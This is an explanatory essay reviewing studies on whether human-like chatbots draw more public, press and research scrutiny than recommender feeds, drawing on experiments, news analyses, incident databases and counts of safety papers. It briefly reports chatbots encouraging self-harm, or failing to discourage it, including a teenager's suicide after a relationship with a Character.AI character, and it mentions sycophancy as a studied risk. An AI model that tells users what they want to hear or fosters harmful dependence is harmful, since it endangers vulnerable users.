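If people scrutinise chatbots more than feeds because chatbots seem human, seeming human should make a system look more dangerous. Psychologists have reasons to expect this and reasons to expect the opposite.

### Why human-likeness could alarm or reassure

People need little prompting to treat machines socially. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments from 1994 in which participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were not dealing with humans. Psychologists call this the "computers are social actors" effect. Later studies suggest that people behave more socially towards technology that gives more human-like cues, so they should treat a chatbot more socially than a content feed.

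According to an influential theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, people see human traits in other things because they know more about humans than about anything else, and they use that knowledge to guess how an unfamiliar thing will behave. They do this more when they badly want an explanation or company. In one experiment, people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human-like.

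People who see a machine this way may also attribute a mind to it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that people often judge minds on two dimensions: agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure.

Human-likeness could make a system seem more risky or less. A machine with agency might have goals of its own and pursue them against us. Robots that look almost human can cause strong aversion, known as the uncanny valley effect, and people sometimes find capable androids threatening. But a machine that seems to have feelings might seem to care about its user, and many studies have found that people like and trust human-like robots more. The claim that scrutiny follows human-likeness is true only if alarm outweighs reassurance. If reassurance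 is stronger, people will worry too little about chatbots.

Some experiments on this question change the wording of a text about a system, while others change the design of a system that participants then use. Neither kind shows how talking to a chatbot every day for a year affects someone. Legislators may know chatbots mainly from the news, where human-like wording is common, so that wording could frighten them even if a human-like design appeals to users.

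### Changing the wording

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test of wording. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommender systems, and edited each set into a human-like version and a plain version with the same facts. The human-like texts used verbs that suggest a mind and made the AI the one acting. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentioned only the mechanisms behind them.

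Each participant read one of these four packets, which were seven or eight pages long, or a fifth packet of unedited articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants in the United States without a background in computer science, 97 of whom had read the warning articles. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. These questions gave 13 outcomes.

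An ordinary significance test can't show that wording has no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one.

A Bayes factor of 8 here means that the data are eight times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it does. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of no effect at 8/9, or about 89%. Hou and colleagues counted values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

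To calculate the second probability, researchers have to decide how large an effect would probably be if it existed. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation *τ* of one eighth of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. If the measured difference is *d* and its standard error is *s*, the Bayes factor for no effect is approximately

√(1 + *τ*²/*s*²) × e^(−*d*²*τ*² / (2*s*²(*s*² + *τ*²))).

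Suppose *s* is 0.06 points, roughly the precision implied by the published results when both technologies are combined. If *d* is zero, the Bayes factor is 8.4 in favour of no effect. If *d* is 0.2 points, it is about 28 in favour of an effect. If *d* is 0.1 points, the result is inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of only 2.1 in favour of no effect. The experiment could therefore detect a shift of 0.2 points but might miss one of 0.1 points.

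The table shows how many of the 13 outcomes fell into each category when Hou and colleagues compared human-like wording with plain wording.

| Comparison | Evidence for no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models only | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommender systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Whether the effect of wording differs between them | 4 | 9 | 0 |

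For the 12 combined outcomes in the first row, the Bayes factors in favour of no effect ranged from 3.8 to 9.2, except for the question of whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

The evidence is weaker on loss of control, the question closest to AI safety. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell by 0.41 points after the plain texts about language models and by 0.29 after the human-like texts. Human-like wording thus reduced worry slightly less, as the alarm theory predicts, but the Bayes factor of 1.9 for no effect is inconclusive. For recommender systems, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, and a Bayes factor of 4.9 favoured no effect.

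The results also depend on the choice of *τ*. When Hou and colleagues halved it to look for smaller effects, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommender systems. No outcome favoured an effect at any value of *τ* they tried. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

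The last row of the table reports a test of whether human-like wording matters more for one technology than for the other, not of which technology worries people more. The raw averages do suggest a difference in worry. Agreement with the loss-of-control statements fell by about 0.72 points after the texts on recommender systems and by about 0.35 after the texts on language models. Hou and colleagues did not test this gap, but their published p-values imply that it is about six times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

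The text's subject therefore seems to have mattered much more than its wording. Readers may have been responding to what language models can do. But the articles also differed in other ways. One on language models stressed how poorly researchers understand them, while those on recommender systems discussed shopping and profits.

A single session of reading the warning text changed some opinions about AI. Readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence of a change in their fear of losing control was inconclusive, probably because the second survey used more extreme statements, which lowered agreement in every group. Agreement fell least among readers of the warning, by 0.14 points.

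All the questions were about AI in general, so someone who had just read about recommender systems may have been thinking of ChatGPT when answering. The experiment therefore can't show whether human-like wording makes people more worried about recommender systems themselves.

In an earlier study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) gave 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. One description in each pair was human-like and the other plain, and participants chose the product they would trust more. When they imagined using the products themselves, they chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

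The two exceptions were recommender systems and personal assistants, for which people chose the human-like description 56% of the time. If these results are real, human-like wording makes a recommender system seem more trustworthy, the opposite of what the alarm theory predicts. With so many comparisons, though, a few such preferences could appear by chance.

The forced choice also does not show how people felt about the products overall. Some participants said they distrusted both and chose the one that seemed less bad. Others considered what could go wrong, and one trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Someone could choose the human-like description every time and still want strict rules for both products.

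### Changing the design

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code, and a friendly or machine-like style. The researchers randomly assigned these features, which combined to make eight versions. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

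The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo raised it by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. None of these features had a detectable effect on trust. The conclusions about risk therefore come from comparing people who found the chatbot more human-like with people who found it less so, a difference that was not randomly assigned.

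People who rated the chatbot one point more human-like gave it 0.218 points more cognitive trust, which means confidence in its competence. Each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link through trust:

0.218 × (−0.320) = −0.070.

Among people with equal cognitive trust, however, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. The overall link is the sum:

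0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084.

So human-likeness went with lower perceived risk through trust, but people who found the chatbot more human-like still thought its advice slightly riskier overall.

Human-likeness went with lower perceived risk among people who thought they knew little about finance, and with higher perceived risk among those who considered themselves knowledgeable. At low knowledge, the link through cognitive trust was −0.093 and the direct link was +0.042, which was too small to distinguish from zero. At high knowledge, the links were −0.060 and +0.161. Leaving aside a small link through emotional trust, the total was about −0.05 at low knowledge and +0.10 at high knowledge. The paper's abstract describes the link through trust as positive in the knowledgeable group, but in the results it stays negative and only the direct link is positive. The reversal is fragile, because in several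 of the researchers' models the effect of knowledge on the direct link is not statistically significant.

Reani and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish cause and effect. People who already trusted the chatbot may have come to see it as more human, for example. "Risk" in this study means the danger of losing money by following the advice, so an investor could think David's recommendation safe and still support strict laws on AI.

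Reani and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results. Kim and McGill (2011) found that human-like gambling machines seemed riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. Aubel and colleagues (2022) found that people perceived more risk in a banking agent when it looked very human-like, though perceived risk did not rise steadily with human-likeness. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a language model as more human-like thought its information was more accurate and rated the possible consequences of misinformation as less risky.

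The largest experiment on design measured trust rather than risk. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 3,500 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. They varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 of these people, in six countries. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, used informal language and showed warmth.

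Participants rated this version 0.39 points more human-like than the most machine-like one on a five-point scale, and they engaged with it more. But in a game with real rewards, they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions. The Bayes factors for no effect on trust were between 12 and 35, which is stronger evidence than Hou and colleagues found for any outcome when they combined the technologies.

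The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased reported trust, while in Japan one version reduced it. With about 100 people per version in each country, these results are only suggestive. They also differ somewhat from those of *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), which finds that human-likeness increases trust in chatbots more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones.

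Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust didn't rise because the human-like versions seemed no more competent or intelligent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), making a chatbot warmer made it seem more human-like, but making it more competent had no significant effect on how human-like it seemed. To test the theory, researchers can therefore vary human-likeness without also varying how capable a system seems.

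Other meta-analyses also focus on how users respond. Klein's *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) collects 800 effect sizes from experiments on text chatbots, measuring outcomes such as attitude, rapport, trust and behaviour. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, report that human-like features affect trust more when an AI acts as a servant than when it acts as a collaborator. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust and the uncanny valley, reports that most studies rely on what people say about their trust, which is a weakness of this literature.

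How much people trust a product is a poor measure of how dangerous they think it is to society, because they can trust their own chatbot and still worry about everyone else's. Too much trust could even be a reason for laws aimed at human-like features, although the users those laws protect would not be alarmed themselves.

### Months of use

Reani and colleagues' participants spent about 43 minutes on the whole study, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first group chatted for about four minutes. Regular users may react differently. Their first impressions might fade as the novelty wears off, or they might treat the chatbot more socially as they get to know it. Akbulut and colleagues describe a third possibility, based on voice assistants, in which lifelike speech leads people to expect competence and repeated use then disappoints them.

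Comparisons between heavy and light users can't settle this, because people choose how much they use AI. In *CompanionSim* (2026), frequent AI users trusted the simulated chatbots more and found them more human-like, but they may have trusted AI to begin with. By contrast, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between people's previous use of AI and how human-like they found their chatbot.

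*CompanionSim* also found that people liked chatbots less, and had less confidence in their competence, when the chatbots acted like companions. Claiming to have a relationship with the user even made the chatbots seem less human-like. If such behaviour puts people off at first, those who keep using companion chatbots are probably an unusual group, and their reactions after a year would be weak evidence of how most people would feel.

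### From worry to demands for regulation

Even if human-likeness makes a system seem dangerous, scrutiny increases only if people act on that fear. Pauketat and colleagues came closest to testing whether they do. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, they described a fictional AI assistant called Corion. They varied whether Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and whether it had moods and felt pleasure or had no feelings. Unlike Hou and colleagues, they changed the supposed facts about the system as well as the wording.

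Autonomy increased participants' belief that AI may harm people in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience, the capacity to feel, increased this belief in only one of three, although it made Corion seem to have a mind far more than autonomy did. Participants were more consistently worried by a machine that acts on its own than by one that feels, which counts against the idea that people fear whatever seems most like a person. Their worry is closer to Shah's reason for concentrating on systems that plan.

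Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI. Sentience increased that support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last. Yet people who thought AI more harmful were much more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

It would be easy to conclude that making people more fearful doesn't make them want bans, but the experiments were too small to show this. In the first, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If the extra fear carried over in proportion, support should have risen by

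0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 standard deviations.

The measured increase was 0.12, which is close to this prediction but too small to distinguish from zero with 254 participants. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, the same calculation predicts an increase of only 0.06. The measured effect was almost zero, with a margin of error of about ±0.10, so that result doesn't rule out the prediction either.

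Research on customers gives another reason to measure actions as well as opinions. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. They concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but still choose or buy from them much as they would from humans. People who say in a survey that they favour regulation might likewise do nothing to bring it about.

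### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use the same software in every group and change only how it is presented. For example, half the participants could see a plain list of recommended videos in an app, while the other half see the same list from a named character who explains each choice in the first person. General capability then couldn't explain a difference in scrutiny between the groups.

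The researchers would also vary optimisation power. In the strong version, the app would rank videos by predicted viewing time. In the weak version, it would replace many of the ranked videos with random ones. The human-like character might make people watch longer, so the researchers would first measure viewing time against a random feed and adjust the share of random videos until the plain and human-like apps were equally powerful.

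Before using the app, participants would read a news article about it in either human-like or plain language. The article would state how much the app increases viewing time, because participants can't respond to its power if they don't know about it. Combining the two designs, two strengths and two wordings would give eight groups. Another set of participants would read the article without using the app, as many voters do. The researchers would question all participants after one day and again after six months to separate first impressions from the effects of long use.

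Researchers would ask participants how dangerous the app is to its users and to society. Participants would then divide 100 hours of a regulator's inspection time among this app and several other systems, so more time for one would leave less for the rest. Finally, they could give part of a cash bonus to an organisation that investigates such apps, which would show whether they were willing to pay for scrutiny.

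The earlier model of scrutiny was *S* = *a* + *bH* + *cP* + *dG*. This design keeps general capability (*G*) fixed and assigns human-likeness (*H*) and optimisation power (*P*) at random. If scrutiny follows human-likeness rather than power, participants should give more inspection hours to the app with the character, and the strength of the ranking should make little difference. If scrutiny follows power, they should give more hours to the app with the strong ranking, with or without the character. If people worry about capability, neither change should matter much.

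The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *δ* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment with two equal halves needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *δ*²

participants. That is about 3,100 for an effect of 0.1. If the character raised perceived danger by 0.1 and half of that carried over into inspection hours, the effect on scrutiny would be 0.05, and detecting it would take about 12,500 people, more than eight times as many as in Pauketat and colleagues' largest experiment. The researchers would also need a separate sample of journalists and legislative staff, because these people have more say than most app users over which systems get investigated.

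## What the news and the public pay attention to

Most studies of AI in the news find articles by searching for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Stories about chatbots usually contain these words, but a story about a feed may mention only "the algorithm" or "social media". The studies are therefore a good guide to coverage of chatbots, but they don't reliably show whether journalists neglect feeds.

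### Before and after ChatGPT

*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, used a broader search. It found 45,034 articles that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or AI in Austrian news from 1991 to 2018. Of a random sample of 1,500 articles, 1,176 dealt with one of these subjects. For each of these, a coder recorded the technology, any risks the article mentioned, and whether anyone in it held somebody responsible for a problem or its solution.

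| Subject | Share of articles | Share mentioning a risk | Share assigning responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 56.6% | 31.8% | 7.1% |
| Automation in general | 18.6% | 43.4% | 19.2% |
| AI | 15.1% | 48.0% | 18.1% |
| Algorithms | 9.7% | 61.4% | 35.1% |

Algorithms got the least coverage, but an article about them was almost twice as likely as one about robots to mention a risk. We would expect the reverse if human-likeness made journalists suspicious. The comparison is rough, because many robots look nothing like people and "algorithms" covers much more than feeds. The total number of articles about risk would also suggest a different conclusion, with about 212 for robots and 70 for algorithms, but that is because journalists wrote so much more about robots.

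Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning", and kept 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. At most of the sites, between 50% and 75% of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. They did not count articles about feeds.

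The coverage also presented AI as a source of danger more often. Software labelled the role that AI played in each sentence, and two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and about vague threats. Fraud and cheating depend on a system that writes well, whether or not it seems like a person.

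*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025) tracked 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2022 to July 2025. It did not cover ordinary feeds. Coverage stayed below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022, was twelve times as high by June 2023, and had nearly halved by March 2025. Software classified less than 30% of the articles as negative.

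*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company CARMA, reports that in 2025 ChatGPT appeared in 36% of AI coverage worldwide, DeepSeek in 19%, Google's Gemini in 11% and Anthropic's Claude in 4%. This is a vendor's own count, but the gaps are large. All four products converse in fluent first-person language, so human-likeness probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT got nine times as much coverage as Claude. ChatGPT had many more users, and DeepSeek was a newcomer.

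Negative coverage of AI may also reflect how journalists cover everything else. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used language models to identify each story's moral and whether its tone was negative. In North America, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles that mentioned AI but were about something else. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points when the researchers compared stories of similar tone. Their results concern AI as a whole because they did not separate chatbots from other systems.

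### What a search for "AI" misses

The largest study of AI risks in the news, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), shows how a search can unintentionally leave out feeds. The researchers collected *New York Times* articles containing "A.I." or "Artificial Intelligence", picked out 31 common phrases related to AI, and added nine more from news reports in a database of AI incidents. The final list includes "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" but has no term for feeds, recommender systems, social media or algorithms. The omission is a natural result of taking most of the search terms from articles that already mention AI.

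Some stories about feeds still matched at least one of the 40 terms. Allaham and colleagues quote left-leaning American outlets that worried about AI being used to "elevate extremist content" online. But a story that blamed "the algorithm" for the same problem would have matched none of the terms.

Organisations that criticise feeds don't always call them AI either. Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media*, a review for parents, describes recommenders as "algorithmic systems" and links them to radicalisation and eating-disorder content. The term "AI" appears only in the name of the principles the organisation uses for its ratings, so a newspaper could report all of these criticisms without mentioning AI.

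To see how much this matters, suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories in a year about harm from chatbots and 100 about harm from feeds. Almost all the chatbot stories mention AI. (This is realistic, since only 209 of the 6,055 articles that Ryazanov and colleagues had collected before their final selection mentioned ChatGPT without mentioning AI.) Suppose that only 20 of the feed stories do. Three searches might then produce these results:

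| Search terms | Chatbot stories found | Feed stories found |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 95 | 20 |
| "AI" or "algorithm" | 96 | 60 |
| "AI", "algorithm", "social media" or "screen time" | 97 | 100 |

Chatbots seem to get almost five times as much attention as feeds in the first search. Feeds no longer look neglected in the third, but that search would also return hundreds of stories that only quote a social media post. If a researcher mistakenly counted 900 of those as stories about feeds, chatbots would look like the neglected technology.

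There is a standard correction:

true number of stories = stories found × precision ÷ recall.

Precision is the share of the stories found that are about the subject, and recall is the share of all stories on the subject that the search finds. In the first search, recall for feeds is 20%, so if all 20 stories found are relevant, the true number of stories about feeds is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100.

Researchers can estimate precision by reading some of the results. Piper and Pearman got 48,201 hits for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", but their filter kept only 8,924 (19%), and some of the rest were about Air India. Estimating recall takes more work because it requires reading a random sample of the stories that the search did not return. Without that step, a low count for feeds could mean either that journalists ignored feeds or that they used other words for them.

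In the Austrian study's sample, for example, about 85 articles mentioned risks of AI and 70 mentioned risks of algorithms. The study searched for both terms, and algorithms account for 45% of these 155 articles. If it had searched only for "AI", their share could have fallen close to zero, depending on how many of the 70 also used that term.

### How human-like the language is

Researchers can also measure whether writers describe a technology as if it were a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated this by hiding the name of the technology in a sentence and having a language model predict which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

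AnthroScore = ln(probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun),

where human pronouns include "he" and "she" and non-human ones include "it". If the model gives human pronouns a 6% chance and non-human ones 2%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means that both are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences about technology, the average was −3.28, which corresponds to a non-human pronoun being about 27 times as likely.

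AnthroScore measures how people write about a system, which can differ from how the system presents itself. Two of the researchers read 400 sentences without knowing their scores, and the sentences they judged to be human-like were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. However, a sentence can score highly even if the system it describes has no human-like features. One high-scoring example, about software that assigns computing jobs to servers, is "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it".

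Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023. The language became more anthropomorphic over time, and papers about language models scored higher than other papers. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the analysis with a simpler measure, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among abstracts that mentioned large language models, this share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

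The results for news were different. Cheng and colleagues scored 13,719 headlines and opening lines from articles that cited the research papers. Their wording was more human-like than that of the abstracts, but the scores did not rise significantly over time. Headlines about language models were not the most human-like, so journalists also used human-like wording for systems that don't talk. All of these articles were about research, though, and stories about lawsuits or new products might read differently.

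Ryazanov and colleagues looked at news more broadly, counting sentences that describe AI as thinking, believing or speaking. The number rose from 190 before ChatGPT's launch to 1,011 afterwards, but the share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Part of the fall came from a cliché of summer 2022, when news sites often reported what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. These reports made up more than a fifth of the pre-launch sentences. The method also misses human names and pronouns. Talk of danger became more common while the share of human-like wording fell, which makes it doubtful that the wording caused the alarm. Hou and colleagues' controlled test adds to that doubt, as it found no large immediate effect of such wording.

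### What surveys ask

Surveys have the same problem with terms as news searches. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in several countries about 13 AI tools. The share who had heard of at least one rose from 78% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. The share who said they had ever used an AI system rose from 40% to 61%, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. ChatGPT was the best known and most used.

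These answers are about named products. Some of the 39% who said they had never used an AI system may have scrolled through an AI-ranked feed the same day. People choose to open a chatbot and usually know its name, but few Instagram users have any reason to learn the name of the software that orders their posts. So we can't tell from high awareness of AI tools whether people know that software ranks their feeds and selects their ads.

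The same goes for worry and for views on regulation. If a survey asks whether the government should regulate AI, some respondents will think of ChatGPT, some of robots and probably very few of the auctions that decide which adverts they see. A fair comparison would describe each system by what it does, such as "software that answers your questions in conversation" and "software that decides which posts you see". It would ask the same people how worried they are about each and which one they would regulate first. Researchers could also add the label "AI" to both descriptions for a random half of the sample. If that half were more worried about feeds than the other half, the label would explain part of the difference between chatbots and feeds.

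### What incident databases record

Incident databases count reports of harm. Volunteers submit entries, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), collects news reports automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218.

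It is hard to tell what share of recorded incidents concern chatbots, recommenders or ads, because researchers often sort incidents by cause or area of risk, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does. A category such as misinformation can include both a chatbot's false answer and a false post that a feed promoted. Counts by company give a better indication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla (39 incidents) and Facebook (36) among the companies with the most entries in the AI Incident Database, each with about 6% of the total. Neither company is known mainly for a chatbot, so impersonal systems are well represented, although some of Facebook's entries may not involve its feed.

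A database's scope matters as much as the terms of a news search. The AIAAIC Repository deliberately covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and it contained 1,009 incidents by September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

Even a database that includes recommenders can undercount them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined three databases to study 1,331 incidents involving children, and explicitly included recommendation. But they assigned each incident only one main failure, the one most directly involved in the harm. If a feed showed a child a video made by someone who then contacted and exploited the child, the main failure would probably be the deliberate misuse, and the count would leave out the feed's part.

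Press coverage introduces a larger bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through to become an entry. Someone must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Sudden, dramatic harm to one person who can speak to the press is more likely to become an entry than slow harm spread over many people.

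These biases multiply, so if a feed's harms are half as likely as a chatbot's to pass each of the six stages, they are 1/2⁶ = 1/64 as likely to become entries. Famous cases can also count more than once, because the OECD's monitor groups news reports within a four-day window and may treat a later article about the same event as a new incident.

A rising count is just as hard to interpret. It can be written as

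recorded incidents = people exposed × harm per person × chance that a harm is recorded.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but three of the 12 were safety tests and three described wider patterns, which leaves six individual cases, three times as many as in 2024. If we take the Reuters Institute's figures for weekly use as a rough guide to exposure, the number of people exposed grew by a factor of 34 ÷ 18, or 1.9. The remaining factor of about 1.6 could reflect more harmful chatbots, more interest from journalists or, with numbers this small, chance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes Google search trends in its model to try to separate real changes in risk from changes in attention.

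### Novelty, victims or human-likeness?

Novelty explains the amount of coverage fairly well. Stories about generative AI multiplied after ChatGPT appeared and had nearly halved by March 2025, although chatbots still talked like people. Image generators, which don't hold conversations, had already had a burst of publicity in the summer of 2022. But novelty doesn't explain why the recorded self-harm cases increased in 2025, when chatbots were no longer new.

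The presence of identifiable victims explains those cases better, and it also explains why systems with no human-like features get attention. Tesla's cars, for example, make the news when they crash. Two of the three cases that Jiao and colleagues use to illustrate common patterns also involve impersonal systems. In one, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. In the other, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

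The content of AI news also counts against human-likeness as the main explanation. Allaham and colleagues sorted the negative effects reported in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories of risk. The category closest to human-like design, which covers over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency, got the least coverage, appearing in 9.3% of articles. Deliberate misuse appeared in more than 30% of articles in every country. If journalists worried about AI mainly because it seems human, we would expect them to write more about people trusting it too much. But the data end in October 2024, before many of the widely reported stories about chatbots and suicide.

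Those stories are the hardest to interpret because they have both an identifiable victim and a human-like system. In the third case described by Jiao and colleagues, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a character on Character.AI. The researchers classified the main failure as over-reliance or misleading human-like design. If they are right, the human-likeness helped make the product dangerous, and a journalist who focused on it was investigating a cause of the harm.

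## What researchers study, and what data they can get

Counts of research papers have the same weakness as counts of news stories. Feeds appear more or less neglected depending on how the counter defines AI safety.

### What counts as AI safety research

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT became popular. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, so safety research doesn't seem to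 have displaced ethics research.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only about 17 papers (0.8%) drew on systems in real use, and about nine (0.4%) audited a system. For ethics papers, both figures were nearly 5%. Silva and Oduro, who were studying whether safety research addresses racial harm, found that eight safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Catastrophic risks were rare topics too, with 28 papers in total on control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Most safety researchers seem to study what they can test on a model directly, although many hope this work will eventually prevent catastrophes.

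These figures can't show that safety researchers neglect feeds, because the definition of safety excludes most research on feeds. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable" systems. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. A recommender system is very good at one task, so a paper about its harms would usually count as ethics and a paper about its accuracy as general machine learning. The definition also depends on capability rather than human-likeness, so it would cover a powerful coding system with no persona and would probably exclude Siri.

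None of Silva and Oduro's 39 subcategories is specifically for papers about recommenders, though some research on feeds may be among the 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse or the 67 on audits of algorithms and bias. They also left out journals and the main conference on recommender systems.

Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva and Oduro's method had classified only 27% of them as safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

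Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Neither list has a term for recommenders or feeds. "Attention economy", "political polarization" and "algorithmic audit" are on the ethics list, so a paper about the harms of feeds would probably count as ethics if the search found it.

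They also found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same side of the divide. A safety researcher may therefore rarely work with anyone who studies feeds, and could underestimate how much research on feeds exists.

Research on chatbots has gaps of its own. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Their search terms, such as "language model" and "transformer", would miss most papers about feeds. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit for joint papers between institutions, they counted 22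 papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

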